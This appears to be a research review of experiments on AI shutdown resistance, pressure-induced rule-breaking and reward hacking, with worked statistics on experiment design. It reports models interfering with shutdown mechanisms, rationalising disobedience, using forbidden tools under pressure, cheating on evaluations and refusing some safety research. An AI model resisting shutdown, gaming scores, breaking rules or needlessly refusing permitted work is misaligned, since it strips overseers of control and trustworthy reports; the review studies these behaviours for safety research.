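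The 7 per cent in the first row looks worse than it is. Nobody had told the model to comply, and DeepMind's team counted only an immediate request for the next problem as compliance. A model that looked around first, or tried to hand in its answers early, counted as non-compliant even if it then let the computer shut down. Palisade counted only successful interference as non-compliance, which explains how Gemini could comply every time in Palisade's test and 84 per cent of the time in DeepMind's.

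The advance warning cut the odds of non-compliance by a factor of about 70. It had a larger effect than the sentence that changed Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate. The next rise in compliance, from 84 to 100 per cent, is harder to interpret because the team changed two things at once. Gemini sometimes did nothing after the shutdown message, apparently as a way of accepting it, so the team clarified the prompt and also told Gemini to keep requesting problems. Some of the 16 per cent of runs counted as non-compliant may therefore have been attempts to comply.

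Gemini's transcripts also often included speculation about whether the shutdown was part of the puzzle. This appeared in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without a warning and 89 per cent of those with one. A second copy of Gemini labelled the runs, and the researchers spot-checked its labels. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where a player who is told that taking the key will end the game may assume that the real challenge is to get around this. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that Gemini 3.1 Pro treated other tests as puzzles too.

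Although the percentage rose from 33 to 89, the number of runs it represents fell from about 307 to 142 because far fewer runs were non-compliant, so the rise doesn't mean that the warning made Gemini more suspicious. The figures also leave out the compliant runs. If Gemini wondered about a puzzle just as often before complying, the thought can't explain why it sometimes didn't comply. The Mythos 5 reruns also showed that a model can keep acting the same way when it no longer treats its surroundings as simulated.

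### Why clearer prompts worked for one team and not the other

DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than DeepMind's prompts. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week project by a participant in an AI safety programme, tested DeepMind's prompt in Palisade's environment. There, o4-mini interfered in about 15 per cent of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none with DeepMind's. The wording therefore matters more than the difference between the two environments, at least for this model. The system prompt, the user prompt and the framing of the questions all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change stopped the interference.

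Palisade's fuller results make it harder to blame confusion alone. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs despite an explicit instruction not to, though other models and prompts produced much less interference. That instruction is hard to misread. It may leave open whether the ban or the task takes priority, but a model that puts the task first in 97 per cent of runs doesn't seem undecided between them.

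Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user message. This was unexpected because developers write the system prompt, and OpenAI says it trains its models to put developers' instructions ahead of users'. If the models had only been unsure which instruction ranked higher, moving this one to the system prompt should have made them more likely to obey it. One possible reason is that the user's request then came after the instruction and closer to the decision, but Palisade said it didn't know the cause.

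The same edit also gave reason to doubt the models' explanation for ignoring the instruction. When the instruction was in the user's message, models often said they had ignored it to follow the developer's higher-ranking instructions. But they ignored it more often when the developer gave it, so Palisade concluded that the stated reason was probably a rationalisation.

### Would a survival drive show up?

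The DeepMind results are good evidence against a strong survival drive. A model with such a drive should have resisted when it learned that its operators would wipe it, and when the shutdown came after the task, but Gemini didn't resist in either case.

The team tried the threat of wiping only with the clarified instruction, which says that shutdown comes before everything else. That instruction is a very strong influence and could have masked a weaker drive. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, found this kind of masking in another test, where an agent sometimes revealed a company's part in the surveillance of a persecuted minority. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference until the researchers had removed several stronger influences.

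Palisade tried a similar threat with a less emphatic prompt. When models were told that they would never run again, interference rose substantially in every model tested. Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional, in which case they may have been playing a familiar role from stories about AI. Another researcher rewrote Palisade's prompt as a scoring rule, under which the model earned points for finishing problems until a shutdown notice arrived, and then for letting the shutdown happen. With that prompt, the threat made no noticeable difference. The combined results fit either a weak preference for survival that clear instructions override, or no such preference and a prompt that led models to role-play.

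### Ordinary reasoning from an assigned goal

One critic thought the DeepMind post had ruled out the wrong explanation. An agent with any task to finish has a reason to stay switched on, even if it doesn't fear being shut down, because it can't finish while it is off. Pursuing one thing because it helps with another is called *instrumental reasoning*. On this view, the models worked out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, and the clarified prompt suppressed the interference because they gave even higher priority to explicit instructions. A developer could suppress any single behaviour this way, but couldn't list in advance every unwanted action that might help with some task.

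Nanda accepted that the models might be reasoning like this about the task in front of them. He called a model that takes its goal from the prompt "a powerful and dangerous tool", and one that carries a goal from one context to the next, perhaps as a result of training, "a dangerous agent in its own right". A developer who controls the goal can also add side constraints, such as a rule that shutdown always comes first, but such a rule may not hold if the goal is the model's own. He thought the shutdown tests were no longer evidence that models carry goals between contexts.

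The critic replied that the danger doesn't depend on a lasting goal. Models could conclude separately in each session that staying on is useful, and they would then behave as though they shared a drive to survive.

Their disagreement is about whether constraints written in ordinary language will hold in situations the developer didn't foresee. Nanda said that a general instruction to obey the user's intent wouldn't have stopped the interference, because the model couldn't tell what the user intended in such a strange situation. That weakens his case for side constraints, since a developer can give only general instructions for unforeseen situations.

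Palisade's own interpretation is closer to the critic's. In *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising post from December 2025, it wrote that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt. It also acknowledged that most behavioural research shows that a model can do something under certain conditions but gives less evidence about why.

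### What a clarified instruction changes

Suppose a factory worker keeps a press running after a warning light comes on, to meet a quota. The manager explains that heeding the light matters more than meeting the quota, and the worker stops at the next warning. Perhaps the worker had been unsure what the manager wanted, or perhaps the worker knew but expected to be judged only on the quota, and stopped once obeying the light counted too. The manager's explanation would have led the worker to stop in either case.

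An instruction to an agent is likewise a working condition that also sets the agent's goal. Telling Gemini that shutdown takes precedence removed any doubt about the user's priorities, but it also made allowing the shutdown part of doing the job well. An agent that had misunderstood the user should comply after this edit, and so should one that pursues whatever its instructions reward.

In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) turn the DeepMind result into a general test. They write that if clarifying the priorities makes a behaviour disappear, ambiguity about the user's intent probably caused it. The test is useful for choosing an environment, because a behaviour that one sentence can remove won't reveal much about deeper motives. But it has the same problem as the factory example when used to identify the cause. The cause matters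 because, under Shah's definition, an agent would be misaligned only if it understood the user's wish and overrode it.

Running the shutdown after the task doesn't help either. With the problems finished, there is no conflict to be confused about and nothing left to gain from staying on. The table gives the interference that each explanation predicts. DeepMind has run the first two tests, and the third is a proposal:

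| Explanation | Shutdown given precedence | Shutdown after the task | Shutdown given precedence, but only finished problems score points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is unsure which instruction comes first | None | None | Little or none |
| The agent pursues its assigned task | None, if the instruction outweighs the task | None | Some, if the points outweigh the instruction |
| The agent has its own goal of staying in operation | Some, unless it cares more about obeying | Some | About the same as without points |

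DeepMind's results are evidence against the third explanation but don't distinguish between the first two. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly found that two other studies of self-preservation couldn't yet distinguish an instrumental motive from simpler behaviour that the scenario itself had triggered.

### Evidence from newer models

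Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, came closer to separating clarity from usefulness. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as keeping a computer running past its scheduled removal. The models took the shortcut in 5.1 per cent of 1,680 runs. Each version of the tasks had 210 runs, and the published differences work out as follows:

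| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut clearly forbidden | 4 |
| Policy on the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut forbidden, task described as critical | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

Both clarity and usefulness made a difference. But the researchers made the shortcut useless only where it was permitted, so the last two rows show that models take a shortcut because it helps, but not that they break rules for that reason. The blocked procedure is better evidence that they break rules to complete the task. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, which accounted for two-thirds of all shortcuts, a reminder of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4, and so did an official way to report being stuck, which gave the agents another way to end the task.

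The newest shutdown tests use requests instead of a mechanism that the agent can interfere with. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and gave seven current models a tool for checking that a request was genuine. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks on the command line) and 1.4 per cent in real developers' sessions. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three, while the small open model Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.

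Uncertainty about who was asking had a large effect on compliance. Fable 5's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was zero when it had the checking tool and 23 per cent in separate runs without it. Such doubt is reasonable, because an agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid a fake request in a file, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Fable 5 stopped in one.

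In the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the shutdown request was genuine. Kimi K3 postponed one shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. DeepMind's critic described this kind of reasoning from an assigned goal. In other cases the agent slipped, agreeing to stop and then choosing the command for postponing. This happened in 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses in these sessions for which the researchers had labelled a reason.

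Five of the six requests ordered the agent to stop. The other said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes, and it produced the least non-compliance on all three sets of tasks. Agents seem to stop readily when they have nothing left to finish, as Gemini did when the shutdown came after its maths problems. The pattern isn't fully reliable, because without the checking tool a request on behalf of a human overseer worked best.

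Palisade Research has also tested a robot controlled by a language model. In February 2026 it reported that explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulated trials but didn't eliminate it.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

When the goal comes from the user, an experimenter can't easily change what the agent gains without also changing what the user seems to want. If a shutdown would leave eight problems unsolved instead of one, an agent bent on finishing has more reason to interfere, but so does a well-meaning agent that is unsure of the user's priorities and guesses that the user would mind leaving eight unsolved.

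The experiment therefore needs to reward the agent for something the user doesn't value. In the simplest version, the user states that shutdown comes first and that unfinished answers don't matter, while a separate scoring rule awards points only for finished problems. The experimenter should first check that the prompt is clear by asking fresh copies of the model what the user wants, then run the task with and without the points. If interference appears only with the points, confusion can't explain it, because the user's instruction is equally clear in both conditions. If it appears in neither, the agent may have been confused in the original test, or it may give instructions more weight than points. Larger rewards would help distinguish these explanations, but the models might then recognise the test.

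A points rule is still part of the prompt, so this version can't detect a goal that the model carries across contexts. To test for such a goal, a commenter on the DeepMind post suggested fine-tuning a drive into a model and then making that drive conflict with a shutdown. Biyani and colleagues also propose testing trained-in goals next. The experimenter would keep the clear instruction and compare shutdowns that block the trained goal with shutdowns that don't.

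*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) suggests that such training is feasible. In conversation, models fine-tuned to treat their continued operation as worth preserving argued against shutdown and replacement. One, acting as a university help-desk assistant, argued for its own survival but didn't refuse or deceive anyone. Nobody appears to have given such a model the maths test.

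A trained model with a known drive to keep running would be a useful positive control for DeepMind's result. If it resists shutdown despite the clarified prompt, then Gemini's perfect compliance is evidence that Gemini has no drive of similar strength. If it also complies 1,000 times out of 1,000, the prompt can hide such a drive, and Gemini's score is much weaker evidence of what Gemini would do without that prompt.

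## Varying working conditions and incentives in the same experiment

The most effective edit in the shutdown tests was a clearer instruction, but it changed both what the agent understood and what it was supposed to achieve, so we can't tell which change made the difference. An experimenter can separate these effects with a factorial design, which varies a working condition and an incentive independently and tests every combination of the two.

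### Two factors and four conditions

Take the disk agent, with invented figures. In half the runs the experimenter pads its history with a great deal of neutral text (high load). In half the runs, an automatic check on free space rewards the agent for deleting the logs it should have kept (a payoff for failing). The table gives the share of runs in which it deletes them:

| | No payoff | Payoff |
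|---|---|---|
| Low load | 2% | 4% |
| High load | 8% | 15% |

The odds of failure at baseline are 0.02 / 0.98, or 0.0204. High load raises them to 0.0870, an odds ratio of about 4.3, and the payoff raises them to 0.0417, an odds ratio of about 2.0. If each factor has the same effect whether or not the other is present, the odds with both should be:

0.0204 × 4.26 × 2.04 = 0.177

That is a probability of 15 per cent, which matches the table, so load and payoff don't interact on the odds scale. Adding percentage points gives only 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 per cent, which would make the other 5 points look like an interaction. The experimenter therefore has to choose the scale in advance. Odds are the better choice because, as in the reliability formula, they can't push a probability above 1.

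If the agent had failed in 30 per cent of runs with both factors, the odds of failure would have been 2.4 times the prediction. The load might have weakened the rule's influence on the agent enough for the payoff to determine what it did, in which case it would make little sense to ask which of the two was the real cause.

Even without an interaction, the failures can't be divided between the two factors by counting how many would be prevented by removing each one. Of every 100 runs with both factors, 15 fail. Removing the load would prevent 11 of these failures and removing the payoff would prevent 7, a total of 18. One solution is to average each factor's effect over the two orders in which the factors can be added. Load adds 6 percentage points if it is added first and 11 if it is added second, an average of 8.5. The payoff adds 2 or 7, an average of 4.5. The averages sum to 13, the whole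 rise from 2 to 15 per cent. In game theory, this average is called the Shapley value.

### How many runs it takes

Small differences between low failure rates require many runs. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of runs per condition is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 5 per cent failure rate from a 10 per cent one takes about 430 runs per condition, and distinguishing 2 per cent from 4 per cent takes about 1,140.

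A factorial design saves runs because each run provides evidence about both factors, but measuring interactions still takes many runs. With failure rates like those in the table, about 400 runs in each of the four conditions would detect a factor that doubles the odds of failure, while detecting that one factor doubles the effect of the other would take about 1,600 per condition. A small experiment that finds no significant interaction is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

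### Twelve factors at once

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), applied this approach to 12 factors. The researchers tested 23 models in 11 simulated environments, for a total of 628,653 runs, and registered their questions and analysis in advance. Each environment gave the model a chance to do something people would disapprove of, which the study calls unsanctioned behaviour. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the AI.

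The study calls six factors strategic because they should matter to an agent that is working out how to reach a goal:

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt gives the model a goal | Instructions about avoiding misaligned actions |
| Whether the model's goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| Whether the model faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
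| Whether a person will review its actions | The amount of irrelevant content |
| Whether the unsanctioned act would work | The date |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | The name of the tag around its reasoning |

These factors have about 7.4 million combinations, so the researchers drew a random value for each factor in every run. They then fitted a logistic regression that assumes no interactions between factors.

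To compare the two groups, they fitted four regressions for each model: one with only the strategic factors (A), one with only the non-strategic factors (B), one with all 12 (C) and one with none (D). Each gets a log-likelihood, a score for how well it predicts what the model did, where a number closer to zero is better. Then:

strategic share = ((A − D) + (C − B)) / (2 × (C − D))

Suppose D is −1,000, A is −940, B is −950 and C is −900. The strategic factors improve the prediction by 60 on their own and by 50 when added to the non-strategic factors. Averaging over both orders, as in the disk example, gives 55. All 12 factors together improve the prediction by 100, so the strategic share is 55 per cent.

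Among the 17 models with enough data, strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the variation the regressions explained, and for most models the share was between 30 and 70 per cent. The share showed no clear trend with capability. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to a conflict between their goal and people's goals, though individual models varied a lot.

Whether the unsanctioned act would work made little difference to how often the models took it. This is some evidence that they were not calculating consequences, since an agent doing so should act less often when acting is pointless. But the models may have missed the clues about whether the act would work, which were often subtle. In one environment, the model had to notice a meeting in the user's calendar, whereas several paragraphs of messages spelled out the goal conflict.

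More irrelevant content increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, and made almost no difference in Google's. A single multiplier for context load, of the kind SPAR-H uses, would therefore not fit all three companies' models.

### What the strategic share measures

Järviniemi and colleagues describe their division of factors into strategic and non-strategic as a judgement call, and it differs from the division between incentives and working conditions. Irrelevant content is the only form of workload among their non-strategic factors. The list leaves out task length and faulty tools, while nobody would expect some of the factors it does include, such as the date or the name of a tag, to matter much. Adding a broken tool to the list could have lowered the strategic share considerably.

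Some of the strategic factors are also ambiguous. One of the stated goals was to prioritize practical outcomes over abstract principles. A model given this goal that breaks a norm may be pursuing the goal against the user's wishes, or may have reasonably inferred that the user wants it to break the norm.

The share also depends on how often each factor varies. The prompt stated a goal in 89 per cent of runs, which left few runs without one for comparison, and the strongest warnings against misalignment were rare too. A different mix of conditions would have produced a different share from the same models. The share also covers only the variation that the regression explains. In a check on a few combinations of model and environment, a fuller regression explained about half of the predictable variation on average, and the 12-factor regression often explained much less.

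Some of the "unsanctioned behaviour" may have been ordinary error. In one environment, the model reviewed transcripts for reward hacking and failed if it recommended deployment even though some transcripts contained reward hacking. Models failed in 51 per cent of these runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that many models often hadn't read all the transcripts. In another environment, a user told the model to email a colleague to oppose a purchase, and newer Claude models often asked for confirmation first. The researchers counted asking for confirmation as unsanctioned because the user was busy and the decision was urgent.

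The researchers repeated the analysis without these two environments and two others whose interpretation they thought debatable. The results hardly changed for the less capable half of the models. For the more capable half, the strategic share fell substantially, and the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts shrank a lot. The growing sensitivity to goal conflict therefore depends heavily on the purchasing environment, where a model could fail by asking a question.

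Some models also recognised that they were being tested. In 30 per cent of the runs that the researchers checked, Claude Opus 4.5 generated text stating that it was, or might be, in a test. The researchers couldn't tell from their data whether recognising a possible test changed its behaviour.

### Circular analysis

In the first versions of the environments, the researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour, so they rewrote the scenarios until it appeared. This creates a risk of *circular analysis*, in which researchers use the same data to choose what to test and to test it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, also calls this "double dipping".

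Suppose an experimenter writes 20 versions of a scenario in which an AI faces replacement, and runs each version 20 times. The threat has no effect, and the true failure rate is 5 per cent in every version. The chance that at least one version will produce three or more failures, a rate of 15 per cent or higher, is still 79 per cent. The experimenter keeps that version, removes the threat, runs it again and gets about 5 per cent. The rate falls because the first result was high by chance, but the fall makes the threat appear to have caused the extra failures.

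Rerunning the chosen version with the threat still in place would expose the mistake. But a rerun won't help if the experimenter has tuned the wording to work together with the threat, because the high rate is then real and removing almost any part of the scenario might lower it.

Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the risk by testing each rewrite on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, not only on the combination most likely to cause trouble. Some bias may remain, because 75 per cent of the runs included a goal conflict and 50 per cent included a threat of replacement, so the rewrites were tested most in those situations. The researchers don't think this is a major problem, but they acknowledge that scenarios built to provoke bad behaviour may be a poor guide to ordinary use.

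### Pressure is both a condition and an incentive

Deadlines and shortages change both an agent's working conditions and what it stands to gain from a shortcut. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models a safe tool and a forbidden one that would supposedly achieve the same result. The safe tool always returned an error, so only the forbidden one could finish the task. The agent then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, gaining power, self-preservation or weak oversight.

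The scores are the percentage of scenarios in which the agent used the forbidden tool. The last column repeats the full-pressure test with a harmless-sounding name for the forbidden tool:

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
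| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

On these averages, pressure multiplied the odds of using the forbidden tool by 3.9. It is hard to tell which kind of pressure caused this, because the most intense "time" message combines a deadline less than an hour away with a warning of near-irreversible losses, and the later messages come from more senior people. The harness also doesn't enforce the deadline. The agent still gets up to 12 turns per message, so the deadline only tells the model about the stakes.

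The full-pressure score also counts misuse at any point in up to 156 turns, compared with 12 at zero pressure. Some of the increase may therefore come from more chances for misuse. An experimenter could measure this by replacing the urgent messages with 12 neutral reminders.

The effect of the tool's name is easier to interpret, because changing the name left the task, the pressure and the warnings about the tool the same. Giving the tool a harmless name doubled the odds of misuse on average. For o4-mini it multiplied them by nearly 8, compared with 2.2 for pressure. This looks like the effect of a badly labelled control, which is a working condition. A harmless name might also make misuse easier to justify, but the benefit of misuse was the same under both names.

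Almost every model said, when asked, that the forbidden tool was not allowed, which makes simple ignorance of the rule less likely.

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, argue that such failures differ from reward hacking because the rules are clear and the agent breaks them only when it can't finish the task by permitted means. They call the cause "agentic pressure". In a preliminary study, they gave travel-planning agents either more than 50 steps without feedback or tools with random faults. Each change made the agents satisfy fewer of the trip's constraints. But long tasks and faulty tools would also cause more errors in an agent that wasn't trading safety for success.

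Their main experiments set up a real conflict, such as a ban on flights and a deadline the user can meet only by flying. An agent that books the flight anyway puts its task ahead of a rule, so this is a payoff-tracking failure, though a working condition created the situation. To separate the two causes, the experimenters would have to test the same ban with and without the overload, and with and without a permitted way to meet the deadline.

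### Later experiments on pressure

Two experiments from late 2026 partly address this problem. *EAIR* (2026) had teams of agents handle customer complaints under mild or strong pressure to meet performance targets. The strong version changed the prompt's wording, the consequences displayed on a dashboard and the manager's warnings together, so the study can't isolate the effect of each. The average payment to customers was $62.83 under mild pressure and $71.96 under strong pressure, both well over the $40 cap.

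The way the teams were organised may have mattered more than the pressure. In 47 of the 48 episodes that exceeded the cap, several agents each made payments they were individually allowed to make. This could happen without any agent intending to break the cap, if none was tracking the total.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) compares agents under sustained financial pressure with a matched control group. It divides the share of compliant runs under pressure by the share in the control group, so a value below 1 means that pressure increased violations. This ratio depends heavily on the control group's violation rate. If violations rise from 2 to 4 per cent, the ratio is 0.98, and if they rise from 50 to 67 per cent, it is 0.66, although the odds of a violation roughly double in both cases. The ratio can therefore be close to 1 even when pressure greatly increases the relative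 frequency of a rare violation.

### When a stated payoff isn't a payoff

Changing a payoff in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent has anything to gain. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in six environments, using every combination of five task framings, three incentive levels and three difficulty levels. In a bargaining game, the models could get more of a shared resource by overstating how much they valued it, but the experimenters deducted a penalty for lying. When the penalty was so large that lying could never pay, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model without reasoning, hardly changed, so its lying mostly didn't depend on the payoff.

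Incentives had much less effect when the prompt only restated or emphasised a goal that the agent already had. On a standardised scale, the average effect was 0.25 for the bargaining penalty and between 0.01 and 0.08 in the four environments with these purely verbal incentives. Zaman and colleagues call verbal incentives "inert", but their effect differed widely between models. When models sorting emails were told in the prompt that certain messages would count against their performance, the effect was about 0.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4, close to zero for Claude Opus 4.7 and exactly zero for GPT-5.5.

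*Artificial Effort* (2026) similarly found that promising models money had no significant effect on their accuracy in cognitive tasks. The study measured effort, not rule-breaking, but it raises the same doubt about experiments that only describe a payoff. If an agent behaves the same with and without the promised points, incentives may not influence it, or it may never have treated the points as worth having. The experimenter needs a positive control, such as a harmless choice between two permitted actions, to show that the agent will change its behaviour to get the points.

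The label "difficulty" can mislead here too, because in this study it means how far manipulation helps the agent succeed. In the sales environment, high difficulty means that the product is defective and an honest answer will lose the sale. Difficulty is therefore an incentive, although it sounds like a working condition. It had the largest effect of the three factors in this environment, so the agent's misleading answers depended most on what it stood to gain from them.

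### Do conditions and incentives interact?

These experiments provide little evidence on whether an overloaded agent is more easily swayed by a payoff. Järviniemi and colleagues tested a few interactions, such as whether an act's effectiveness matters more when the prompt gives the model a goal or when nobody will review its actions. They found nothing significant and didn't look further, partly because such estimates are so uncertain. They don't describe testing any combination of workload and payoff.

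The disk experiment could test this directly. The payoff would have to be one that the agent has been shown to respond to, and the load would have to come from a longer history, not from a message saying that the agent is busy. With failure rates like those in the invented example, detecting a doubling of the payoff's effect under load would take about 6,400 runs, all on a single task.

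## Whether working conditions explain most failures seen so far

Controlled experiments can separate the effects of working conditions from those of incentives in a particular task, but they don't show how common each cause is among the failures agents have actually had. A sceptic could argue that agents constantly fail for ordinary reasons, such as a long job, a vague request or a broken tool, and that proper investigation usually finds an ordinary cause even for the few failures that look like misconduct. On this view, we should assume an alarming new failure has an ordinary cause until someone has ruled that out.

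Several researchers hold parts of this view. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025), criticises research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers reported striking moments, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without checking how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded his own chimpanzee's sessions, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

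Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and attributes beliefs and wishes to models too readily. They argue that researchers shouldn't use perfect behaviour as the baseline, because random variation will produce some bad actions without bad intent. They also suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless cover story. For example, an experimenter could tell a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts, it is less alarming that it wavers between continuing maths problems and allowing a shutdown.

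However, they say only that the evidence is too weak for strong claims either way, and they don't think future scheming is unlikely. They also accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated in one set of chess games, trying to rewrite the board position in 74 per cent of them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* comes closer to the sceptical claim, because it says investigations of worrying behaviour have largely found benign explanations.

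### Most failures, most harm or the worst harm

"Most" could refer to the number of failures, the number of harmful incidents or the severity of the harm. Suppose the disk agent fails 1,000 times. Working conditions cause 990 of these failures, 20 of which destroy data the user can't recover. Incentives cause the other ten, eight of which also destroy data permanently. Working conditions then explain 99 per cent of the failures and 71 per cent of the harmful ones, but they don't explain the most severe failure if that was one of the eight, such as the deletion of a company's backups.

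### Failures in ordinary use

The sceptical claim is strongest for the number of failures. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected 1,196 failures from public bug reports and code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They attributed 51.7 per cent to the agent, 47.5 per cent to external causes such as a service being down, and the rest to a mixture. They also classified 397 failures described in research papers, and the two collections look very different:

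| Type of failure | Share on GitHub | Share in research papers |
|---|---|---|
| External tool or service fails | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| Agent misuses a tool | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Input has the wrong format | 5.4% | 0% |
| Agent misinterprets what it perceives | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| Agent plans badly | 0.7% | 8.1% |

Li and colleagues' "agentic" category covers avoidable behaviour by the agent, whatever caused it, so it could include both careless tool calls and deliberate shortcuts. But external causes account for nearly half the GitHub failures, so working conditions explain a majority if they also caused at least about one in 20 of the agentic failures.

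Bug reports probably understate payoff-tracking failures, because programmers usually report what visibly breaks. When an agent games a test, the test passes, and perhaps nobody notices. The GitHub records also end in August 2025, and Li and colleagues warn that each failure's share of the records doesn't measure how common it is in use.

An older scheme, MAST, has 14 types of failure for groups of agents working together. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from seven software frameworks and more than 200 tasks. The types cover faults in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking or stopping, but none identifies a motive. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives shares for these types, including 11.8 per cent for ignoring explicit task instructions, 9.1 per cent for wrongly approving faulty output and 6.8 per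 cent for failing to ask for clarification.

Broad labels can also hide many different causes. *ProbeAgent* (2026) sorted 961 agent failures into eight fixed categories and labeled 264 of them incomplete work. When the study instead grouped failures by what the agent had done or omitted, those 264 fell into 163 groups. In one group, the agent handed a customer to a human and then skipped the required closing steps. The largest group across all 961 failures had only 11, so no single mechanism dominated.

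Studies based on transcripts find familiar working conditions behind the failures. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) identified four recurring patterns in 900 runs: acting before checking the facts, replacing missing items with plausible alternatives, being misled by distractors, and making malformed tool calls or getting stuck in loops under load. In the two-week live trial that Shapira and colleagues ran, agents rarely started work unprompted, even when told to act autonomously, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. The scheduling software was faulty for part of the trial, but the agents behaved the same way after the researchers repaired it. This is some evidence that those agents, at least, did not have strong goals of their own.

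### Alarming cases with benign explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of worrying behaviour with benign explanations, including the shutdown tests and others already discussed. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after Anthropic had planted defamatory material about the company in the real ones. The model had interpreted the material as a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, and it had been trained to ignore such attacks, but its behaviour looked like deception to protect Anthropic. Claude models also refused to help with some safety research, apparently because they took the requests for attempts to get around their safeguards.

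"Benign" doesn't always mean that working conditions caused the behaviour. The list also includes Claude Mythos Preview, which took overly aggressive actions that users wouldn't have approved of. Anthropic attributes this to the model's drive to complete the user's goals outweighing the riskiness of its actions. This is still a payoff-tracking failure, even though it is less sinister than a hidden goal.

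The list isn't a random sample either. Its stated purpose is to show that worrying behaviour often has benign causes, so readers can't tell from it how many investigations ended differently. Researchers have also disputed some of the explanations, including the one for the shutdown tests. The ten examples show that alarming transcripts can be misleading, but they don't establish that most are.

### Cheating for a score

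Reward hacking is the most direct evidence against the sceptical claim that working conditions explain most failures seen so far. An overloaded agent's mistakes will usually lower its score, so chance is a poor explanation when an agent's departures from the task repeatedly raise its score.

Cheating is now common enough to distort measurements of what models can do. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about METR's findings, 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating.

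That figure is a share of apparent successes, not of all runs. If an agent appeared to succeed in a quarter of its runs, successful cheating would account for 4 per cent of all its runs, and failed attempts to cheat would add to that. A hard task can also lead an agent to cheat when its honest attempts fail, so the task's difficulty and the score may both be causes of the cheating.

Cheating can depend heavily on the setting. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated blatantly at puzzles and that instructions rarely stopped it. Most of the cheating disappeared when the model's opponent was a human. Perhaps the model treats a puzzle without a human opponent as a game in which any tactic is acceptable. That would make the behaviour less worrying, but the cheating still wouldn't be accidental.

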